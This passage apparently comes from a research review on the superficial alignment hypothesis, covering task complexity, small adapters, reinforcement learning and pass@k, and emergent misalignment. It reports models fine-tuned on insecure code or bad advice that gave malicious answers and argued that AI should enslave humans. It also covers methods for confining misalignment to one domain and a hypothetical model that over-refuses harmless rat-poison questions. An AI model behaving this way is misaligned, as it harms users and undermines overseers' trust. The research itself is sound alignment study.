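According to Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the two sides were arguing past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". They replace these terms with a quantity of information. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

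C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the same minimum for programs that can also read θ, the weights of a given model. A program that solved 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. A program that can use a pretrained model might be little more than a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold for "low", so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

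No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths. But the length of any program that reaches a given score is an upper limit on the complexity, so the researchers built many programs and kept those for which no other program was both shorter and higher-scoring. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, and some contained the trained weights of an adapter, a small set of numbers added to a frozen model. These three kinds correspond to the older arguments that a prompt, a few examples or a few changed parameters are enough. The new measure puts all three on one scale.

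The length of a program includes its Python script but not standard software libraries. Text counts at its size after the model compresses it. A token to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10.

The experiments tested the base versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as "use only lowercase". Before any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. The scripts alone took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, depending on the method, so this program had room for at most 285 bytes of examples or prompt. A program of 151 kilobytes, more than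 270 times as long, raised the model's score to only 78.4%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. The best IFEval scores required programs of a little over a megabyte.

Raghavendra and colleagues' finding is consistent with this, because the first few hundred bytes can bring most of the gain while the last few points still require many more.

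### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared random, pretrained and post-trained weights of the two smaller models. Pretraining made high scores possible. With Olmo3 7B, the best GSM8K score that any program reached was 1.1% for random weights and 67.6% for pretrained ones. Reaching 67.6% took a program of 5 million bits (625 kilobytes), and reaching the maximum on IFEval took about 3 megabytes. With the pretrained SmolLM3, GSM8K scores levelled off only at 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either model's scores. The researchers conclude that a program of less than a kilobyte can then give access to strong performance.

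The direction of this change is convincing, but its size is uncertain. SmolLM3's weights take up six gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the program stored a fully fine-tuned model. The data that produced those weights take up only about 30 million bits, so in principle a program of about 4 megabytes could store the data and repeat the training. That would lower the upper limit by a factor of more than a thousand.

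Two other factors could make post-training's contribution look larger than it was. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Most of their experiments also used base models from before midtraining, so midtraining may account for some of the fall in complexity.

### From parameters to bytes

The most common adapter, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At the smallest setting, A is a single column and B a single row, with 8,192 numbers between them. At 16 bits each, they take up 16,384 bytes. Adapting four such matrices in each of 32 layers multiplies this by 128, to about 2.1 megabytes. The full weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes.

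Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below this. They compute the dominant directions of each frozen matrix and train only a few numbers that control how to recombine them. Many matrices can share the same numbers. Training 13 of these 16-bit parameters (208 bits, or 26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%.

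This result is less impressive than it first appears. The starting model had already been instruction-trained, and in a second evaluation in the same paper it scored 88.2% before the 13 parameters were trained and 91.8% after. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The 26 bytes also exclude the code that builds the adapter, which counts toward task complexity. Still, the gains extended to harder tests. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

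Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt. In their GSM8K run, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, or 11 kilobytes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to fit every token of the written solutions, including details irrelevant to getting the answer right.

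### What a short program can specify

A 208-bit adapter is too small to store an arbitrary new feature direction, which takes 65,536 bits in 4,096 dimensions at 16 bits per number. The adapter can only change how strongly the model uses combinations of directions already in its weights. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights, and that training may only have to change the style, for instance towards longer answers.

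The same reasoning applies to requests about poisoning humans and requests about poisoning animals. If the base model already separates the two, one sentence in a prompt may be enough to specify which to refuse. If it has no usable pattern for separating them, the developer must label each request. Labels for 10,000 requests would take up to 10,000 bits and would not help the model classify a new request.

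But a short program doesn't prove that the model already had the distinction. One line of Python can convert any answer to lowercase, whatever the model represents. Training code can also build new features if it runs for long enough, and a few kilobytes of it could in principle generate practice problems, check the answers and train a model on them for months. Task complexity measures the information in a program, not how much computation the program performs. A low value therefore supports the view that post-training selects among existing distinctions only when the adaptation is also brief or leaves most of the weights unchanged.

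The fall in complexity also shows that post-training changed the models substantially. Getting the best performance from Olmo3 7B took hundreds of kilobytes or more of added information before post-training and almost none afterwards, because post-training had put that information into the weights. It also raised SmolLM3's best result on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make the old scores easier to reach. "Superficial" is a poor word for these changes, and Laubrock's exchanges between checkpoints are further evidence against it, since they traced changes to early layers.

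None of these programs had to preserve the model's other behaviour. A program could reach its target on GSM8K while making the model worse at everything else, and its length would not reflect the damage. Measuring selectivity this way would require a score that rewards both refusing requests about poisoning people and answering those about poisoning rats. The number of extra bits needed for each further point would then show how hard it is to make a given base model precise, which is the subject of the version of the thesis about difficulty.

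### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Much of the recent argument concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Researchers usually measure its effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, that chance is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. Training that only makes solutions the model can already produce more likely should therefore raise pass@1 a lot and pass@256 very little.

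Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

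Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The limit did not hold for every kind of post-training. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning consistently beat its own base model, at both small and large k.

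Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens responsible for this gain. They let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

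This is weaker support than it first seems for the view that reinforcement learning only brings out what is already there. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Sampling that favoured the base model's likeliest solutions also brought no consistent gain on these problems. Training had therefore changed a small number of token choices in ways that the base model's own probabilities didn't favour, and the base model could continue from there.

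The best evidence for new abilities comes from problems that the starting model never solved. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used mazes to test a model that reads images. On mazes with at least two turns and five steps, the original model never succeeded in up to 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of those with two turns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed mathematics problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but as it continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

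*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen, and treats this as evidence of new ability. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that. If the starting model could already solve a task in 5% of attempts, it would succeed at least once in sixteen attempts 56% of the time. If training raised that rate to 35%, the trained agent would succeed at least once in two attempts 58% of the time, which is slightly better even though the starting model could already solve the task.

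A capability boundary is useful only if it refers to a realistic number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary as the set of problems that a model would solve at least once under unlimited sampling. But a language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, this set already includes every problem whose solution the model could write down.

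### When there is something to reward

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the two sides have studied base models in different states, and shows the difference in a toy task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. Another adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. The test problems combine two to four operations. Qu gave small models different supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each, rewarding only completely correct solutions. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows.

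| Supervised training | pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model in the top row performed each operation perfectly in isolation but never combined them correctly, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. With 100 examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning greatly extended what the model could solve in 64 attempts. With 300, it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, which is closer to what Yue and colleagues found.

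Gemma-3-1B also solved none of the test problems after training on separate operations, but reinforcement learning brought it to 47.6%, apparently because it had a few rare successes to start from. Qu checked the 2,000 training problems and found that Gemma had already solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts. The models were small and the task artificial, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish whether testing the separate skills predicts anything that pass@k doesn't.

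If the same holds for refusals, reinforcement learning has a limit that supervised fine-tuning doesn't. Suppose a model refuses requests about rat poison 999 times in 1,000, although its activations clearly separate them from requests about people. With eight attempts per prompt, a helpful answer appears for fewer than one prompt in a hundred, so the scoring system almost never has one to reward. A few supervised examples of helpful answers could raise that rate, much as the 100 combined examples did for Qwen. Reinforcement learning could then use a distinction that the base model already represented.

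## Fine-tuning on data that fit both a narrow and a broad rule

According to the default version of the thesis, when training examples fit several rules, the base model's representations determine which one the model learns. For example, if a model is trained on refusals to help poison people and no example mentions rats, the refusals fit both a narrow rule against helping to poison people and a broad rule that also covers poisoning rats.

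To test which rule a model learns, researchers choose training examples that fit both rules. They check that the model can learn each rule when the examples fit only that one, then record which rule it follows on new inputs where the two give different answers.

### Features that are easier to read

Around 2019, two findings about BERT, an early Google language model, seemed to contradict each other. Probes could identify who did what to whom from its activations with more than 90% accuracy. But when researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify whether one sentence implies another, it labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In the fine-tuning data, the first sentence did imply the second in 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap.

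In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities determine whether a model uses a misleading feature when its activations contain a better one. The first is how easily a classifier can learn each feature from the pretrained model, measured by description length in bits. The second is how many training examples contradict the misleading feature.

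The first experiment used a small network with no pretraining to classify sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was whether the number 2 appeared. When the true feature was whether the number 1 appeared, its labels took about 0.3 kilobits to convey, roughly the same as the misleading feature's labels. The network then learned the true rule with only 200 counterexamples among 200,000 training examples. When the true feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its labels took about 398 kilobits, and the network kept relying on whether 2 appeared even when a large share of the examples contradicted that rule.

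The same pattern appeared in pretrained models. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and other models on 20 sets of English sentences they had built, each pairing a rule of grammar with a misleading cue such as sentence length. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to follow the rule instead of the cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning.

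However, the explanation is partly circular. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training all of the model's weights to detect a feature. Their measure therefore reflects how fast fine-tuning can learn the feature as well as what the pretrained activations contain, and it is unsurprising that fine-tuning tends to use what it learns fastest.

### Having a feature and using it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same ambiguous data.

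The dataset has 20 tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". A typical positive example, which has both features, is "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." A typical negative example, which has neither, is "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase", where "destroying" is not the main verb. The test sentences have one feature without the other and come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar sentence pattern.

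Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with sentences for which the two rules gave different labels, and labelled them by the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer of these sentences to learn the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of separating examples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
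| 1 million | Never completely, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often without any |

In a task that contrasted irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, the public RoBERTa needed 10 separating sentences in 10,000, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

In control tasks, where only one rule fitted, nearly all the models learned it. The exceptions were two linguistic features in models that had seen less than 100 million words, and Warstadt and colleagues excluded runs that failed the controls. A lack of the linguistic features therefore can't explain these differences, since most models could represent the linguistic feature long before they relied on it over the surface one. The choice also depended on the pair of features. Even without examples that separated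 the two rules, most models ignored sentence length but readily relied on capitalisation.

This comparison tests the default version by giving the same examples to models whose pretraining differed. It is imperfect because Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, and the public RoBERTa was also trained on other kinds of text. The tasks also concern grammar, and the models are tiny by present standards. Still, the result shows that more pretraining can change which rule a model learns, and that a developer can override that rule with very few examples if they are the right ones.

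### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of ambiguous training data in larger models came about by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked about unrelated topics, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad rule, to give harmful answers to everything, because they contained no harmless answers to other questions.

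In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why models learn the broad rule. They used GPT-4o to write harmless questions on a topic such as medicine, with one correct and one subtly incorrect answer to each. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers made every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, broadly misaligned. They measured misalignment by asking the models eight open-ended questions and having a language model grade the answers. The misaligned answers included a recommendation that doctors perform unnecessary surgery for money, a claim that men are natural leaders, and praise of AI as superior to people.

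Models fine-tuned on different topics changed in much the same way. For each model, Soligo and colleagues computed the direction from its mean activations on aligned answers to its mean activations on misaligned ones. The directions from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports had cosines above 0.8 with one another. Adding such a direction to the activations of an ordinary chat model made it misaligned. Removing one from a misaligned model largely restored normal answers, even when the direction came from a model trained on another topic.

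### Making a model misaligned in one domain only

After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other topics did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Reducing that share to a twelfth eliminated the general misalignment, but it also cut the medical misalignment to below 5%.

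Soligo and colleagues then added a penalty to the training objective. For questions outside medicine, it measured how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next token had moved from the original model's. The measure, called KL divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training therefore minimised

(error on the bad medical answers) + β × (KL divergence on other topics),

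where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough β, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

A model trained with a weaker penalty could learn the broad rule and still give no misaligned answers to the general questions, because the penalty kept the rule's effect too small to show. When the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to such a model, it became broadly misaligned. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not become broadly misaligned under the same scaling.

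### Why training favours the broad solution

The researchers directly compared a narrow and a broad solution to the same task. They did this for a single steering vector and for two sizes of adapter, all at one middle layer.

They first rescaled each solution to a range of sizes and recorded the error on the bad medical advice. The broad solution reached a lower error at a smaller size, which they call greater efficiency. To measure stability, they replaced a solution x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. This keeps the length the same, while a larger ε replaces more of x with noise. For any given ε, the error rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one. Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models returned to the broad solution.

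The difference in size matches the two-input linear example, where the selective update was the longer one. But both updates in that example fitted the training data perfectly, so the example doesn't explain why the broad solution has a lower error on medical questions, the only kind in the unpenalised training data.

One possible reason is that a narrow rule includes a condition, and training heavily penalises even rare mistakes in applying that condition. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives each token of the bad advice a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose a narrow model gives these tokens a probability of 0.55 on 95% of the questions but only 0.001 on the other 5%, which it mistakes for non-medical ones. Its average probability is higher, at 0.52, but so is its average loss, at 0.91. This account is speculative, and its obvious weakness is that language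 models are good at recognising medical questions and should rarely make this mistake.

Training doesn't seem to reach the narrow solution by chance either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. They hoped that some schedule would lead to a different solution, but found no run that was clearly better aligned in general than another that fitted the training data equally well.

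These results support the default version of the thesis over the hard-limit version. The penalty produced a model that was misaligned only on medical questions, which would have been impossible if the models had lacked a usable distinction between medical and other questions. Ordinary fine-tuning did not use that distinction. The results also fit the cost version, because the narrow solution needed a larger change to the weights and extra data on other topics. Because of that extra data, the spillover theorem doesn't rule out the narrow solution.

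Soligo and colleagues don't show that the preference for the broad rule comes from pretraining. The closest evidence in the study is a third comparison, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, in which the broad direction influenced a model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one did. This suggests that the broad direction represents something that matters for predicting ordinary text. But Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they did no pretraining experiments, that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how other models will generalise.

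### Persona features in a base model

If pretraining is responsible, the base model should already contain something like the broad rule. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to compare feature activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several features for misaligned personas (kinds of character or speaker) had become more active, and the feature for a toxic persona controlled the misalignment most strongly. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models without safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of that training.

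The autoencoder in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* had 2 million features and was trained on activations from the GPT-4o base model, so its directions existed before GPT-4o became an assistant. The post also describes features that became less active after training on bad advice, many of which respond to explanations, advice, or answers in question-and-answer text. Increasing the activation of the feature that had fallen most reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1%.

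That feature responds most to instructional writing on web pages and, in conversations, to the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Assistant training seems to have reused a feature the base model already had for helpful explanation, connecting it to the start of the assistant's turns. Training on bad advice then weakened it.

Steering with a misaligned-persona feature could make a normal model misaligned or a misaligned one normal. But many of the helpful features that best repaired misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned when the researchers lowered them. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned-persona features drive misalignment and the helpful features protect against it.

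This evidence is limited because an autoencoder trained on a base model would miss any features that fine-tuning created. Even if a persona feature came from pretraining, its existence alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning uses it instead of a narrower feature.

How easily emergent misalignment can be reversed is also less certain than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an even faster recovery in its first experiments, but traces most of that speed to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. Once the lengths matched, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect surface properties of the data.

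### Tracing the personas to documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the kinds of text behind these features. They fine-tuned four open chat models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good answers in the same domains.

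The researchers picked 126 of the features that had changed most, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar behavior. Steering with 25 of these made a normal model misaligned. Steering with the strongest, a feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering with features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect, so the misalignment is not a general side effect of steering.

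Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The documents that activated the sarcasm features covered widely different subjects but shared a mocking tone, so a developer who wanted to remove the sources of such features from the training text couldn't find them all by topic.

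Fine-tuning on these documents mostly failed to cause emergent misalignment. The researchers turned 1,000 documents for a feature into answers to matching questions, keeping the human author's content and tone. At most 4.6% of the answers after fine-tuning were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, misaligned answers from Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with 9.6% incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents led to only 4.0% misaligned answers, so the content of the documents mattered as well as the form.

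Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, which would explain why text in the form of an assistant's answer works best. They leave open whether the question-and-answer format matters or something about text written by a language model. Human writing can also cause broad misalignment. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, the answers with the most downvotes had this effect. But the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment too, so part of the effect may come from the loss of earlier safety training rather than from a bad persona.

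The tracing is suggestive evidence that pretraining plays a role. The documents came from a public collection used in place of the models' undisclosed training data, and a document can strongly activate a feature without having helped create it. The four models were also chat models before the harmful fine-tuning, so some of their features could have come from post-training. Adding or removing such documents during pretraining would test the link directly, but Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do this.

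### Predicting misalignment before it happens

A model with emergent misalignment may answer one general question harmfully and another normally. If pretraining shapes how harmful behavior spreads, some of this variation should be predictable from the model as it was before the harmful training.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the base model's and the chat model's activations on the evaluation questions without answers. They measured how far each question's activations extended along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to predict from these measurements how harmless the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness, whether they were based on the base model's activations or the chat model's.

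The base model's own answers were a weaker guide to the misaligned models' scores. On the two larger sets of questions, its harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with theirs, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning the earlier model on different narrow datasets doesn't give the same pattern of scores each time, so the earlier model can't be the only thing that determines the pattern.

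Some of this predictability could come from the questions themselves, which differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. Asking what to do about an annoying husband leaves plenty, while asking for a check of some cooking tips leaves little. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate 240 prompts for how much room they left, without seeing any answers. Prompts with more room for harm tended to get more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. The activations in Zhang and colleagues' study may contain the same information about the questions, in which case they would predict the scores without explaining why the model generalises broadly.

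### Changing the pretraining in an artificial language

Askin and colleagues varied the pretraining in an artificial setting small enough that they could train many models from scratch. Each prompt is a sequence of three to six abstract steps, each written as a short string of tokens. A domain determines which steps can occur and in what order, and a task determines which of them the answer should repeat. Every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, these are the last step and the first.

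The researchers labeled one answer wanted and the other unwanted, though neither is harmful. They pretrained models the size of GPT-2 small on a mix of both kinds of answer, then trained them to give the wanted answer for every task in every domain. Finally, they fine-tuned each model for eight steps on unwanted answers to one task in one domain, and measured how often it gave unwanted answers in the other 95 combinations of task and domain.

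The four pretrained models differed by design only in the share of unwanted answers in their pretraining data, which ranged from 32.5% to 100%. To adjust for differences in how well the final fine-tuning worked, Askin and colleagues divided the rate of unwanted answers outside the combination they had trained on by the rate within it.

| Task used for the narrow fine-tuning | Unwanted answers elsewhere | As a fraction of the rate in the trained combination |
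|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15–18%, with no clear trend | 0.27–0.31, with no clear trend |
| Hardest | Rose from about 7% to 15% | Rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 |

On the hardest task, the effects of the same narrow fine-tuning spread further when the model had seen more of the unwanted answers in pretraining. Askin and colleagues suggest that when a task is hard to learn, the model needs this exposure to build the representations through which the change spreads. In a separate experiment on six tasks, changes spread most from one domain to others on the tasks that a model had learned best, perhaps because the model used the same computation for each of those tasks in every domain.

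This is the most direct evidence that pretraining affects the spread, but it is limited to four pretrained models and a trend on one of two tasks. A larger share of unwanted answers also means a smaller share of wanted ones, and the model at 100% had never seen a wanted answer before its alignment training. The trend could therefore come from seeing more unwanted answers or from seeing fewer wanted ones. The artificial answers have no meaning, so nothing corresponds to a villain or a toxic persona, and Askin and colleagues say it is an open question whether the pattern holds in natural language. Li and colleagues found better control after exposure to toxic text, so it is too early to conclude that less exposure to bad text is always better.

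### How broad the broad rule is

Critics of this research have questioned whether the misalignment is as broad as its name implies. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice differ in topic, but in both the model tells a person to do something risky. A model trained to give one that then also gives the other may have learned to give bad advice, which is a much narrower rule than being evil.

Askin and colleagues' main experiment in natural language supports part of this objection. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers for each combination. Misalignment spread easily between topics when the task stayed the same, and less easily between tasks. It did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, though, perhaps because in both the model can tell the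 user directly what to do.

The type of task used in training also affected how much misalignment resulted overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over all 12 combinations was 69% after training on harmful tutoring and 60% after harmful advice, but only 23% after harmful summaries. Earlier evaluations mostly varied the topic and used only questions that ask for advice or opinions, so they would tend to overstate how far the misalignment spreads.

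Soligo, answering a critic online, treated the dispute as largely one of definition. The researchers use "domain" to mean a category of subject matter, so they count a shift from bad medical advice to harmful answers on other subjects as broad generalization. The objection also doesn't explain praise of AI as superior to people, which isn't advice and would not be expected from a model that learned only to give bad advice.

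For the default version, the pattern of the spillover matters more than its exact breadth. The models seem to group requests largely by the kind of response they call for, so harmful medical training may affect finance questions that call for a similar response and leave some medical questions unaffected. Where the effect spreads therefore depends on how the model represents requests, and a developer who considers only the topic of the training data will test for it in the wrong places.

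### Restraining chosen features during training

If a few features represent the broad rule, keeping them fixed during fine-tuning should let the model learn the narrow rule without the broad one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *BLOCK-EM*. They wanted the model to give incorrect financial advice, as in its training data, but answer other questions normally. This is a demanding test of selectivity because the behaviour to be learned and the behaviour to be prevented are so similar.

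They first fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice without any restraint and looked for features at layer 20 that had changed. They kept features that could both make the original model misaligned and repair the misaligned one when used for steering, and selected 20. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. If a feature promotes misalignment, and z is its activation in the model during training and z₀ its activation in the original model on the same text, the penalty is

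λ × max(0, z − z₀)²,

where λ sets its strength. A rise from 2 to 5 costs 9λ, while a fall from 2 to 1 costs nothing. For features that protect against misalignment, the penalty applies to falls instead. All other features can change freely.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers, and the model remained about as good at giving bad financial advice. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. Much of this incoherence was avoidable, because when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its normal level.

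The same 20 features also worked when the training data concerned health, law, careers and other subjects, which is further evidence that different kinds of bad advice lead to much the same broad solution. Averaged over six domains, one setting of the penalty removed 93% of the emergent misalignment. Penalising random features did not have this effect. The same setting raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%.

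Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method of restraining features with a KL penalty like the one Soligo and colleagues used, and with inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt. With that request, the examples fit the rule "give bad advice when asked to" and no longer favour giving it unasked. Restraining the features prevented more misalignment than either alternative for the same loss of performance on the narrow task.

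Misalignment gradually returned over several passes through the same data, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so getting around the penalty did not require changing those layers. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched layer 20 again in a model in which misalignment had returned, they found new features that could steer it towards misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment consistently lower.

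## Experiments that add unwanted text to pretraining

Most fine-tuning experiments do not show whether pretraining is why a model learns one rule rather than another. Li and colleagues tested pretraining's effect directly by adding toxic text, such as insults, obscenities and threats, to the pretraining data.

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data so that the model won't imitate it. Li and colleagues expected a model pretrained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more distinctly, which would let developers suppress toxic output with less damage to the rest of the model's behavior.

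### Rare features in a tiny transformer

They first tested the idea on a four-layer transformer small enough for them to measure every feature. Its training text came from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols according to its own rules. Each generator could produce four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as one feature, so the model had to fit 12 features into four-dimensional activations.

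For this model, the highest entanglement must be at least 0.43 (the Welch bound). For N directions in M dimensions, the squared cosines between all pairs, including each direction paired with itself, add up to at least N²/M, which here is 12²/4 = 36. The 12 self-pairs contribute 1 each, so the other 132 pairs contribute at least 24, an average of at least 0.182. At least one pair therefore has an absolute cosine of √0.182 ≈ 0.43 or more.

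Li and colleagues varied how much text one generator contributed and trained ten models on each mixture. When the generator contributed little, its features were more entangled than the other features. As its contribution grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8. That average is nearly twice the bound, so training left the directions far from evenly spread.

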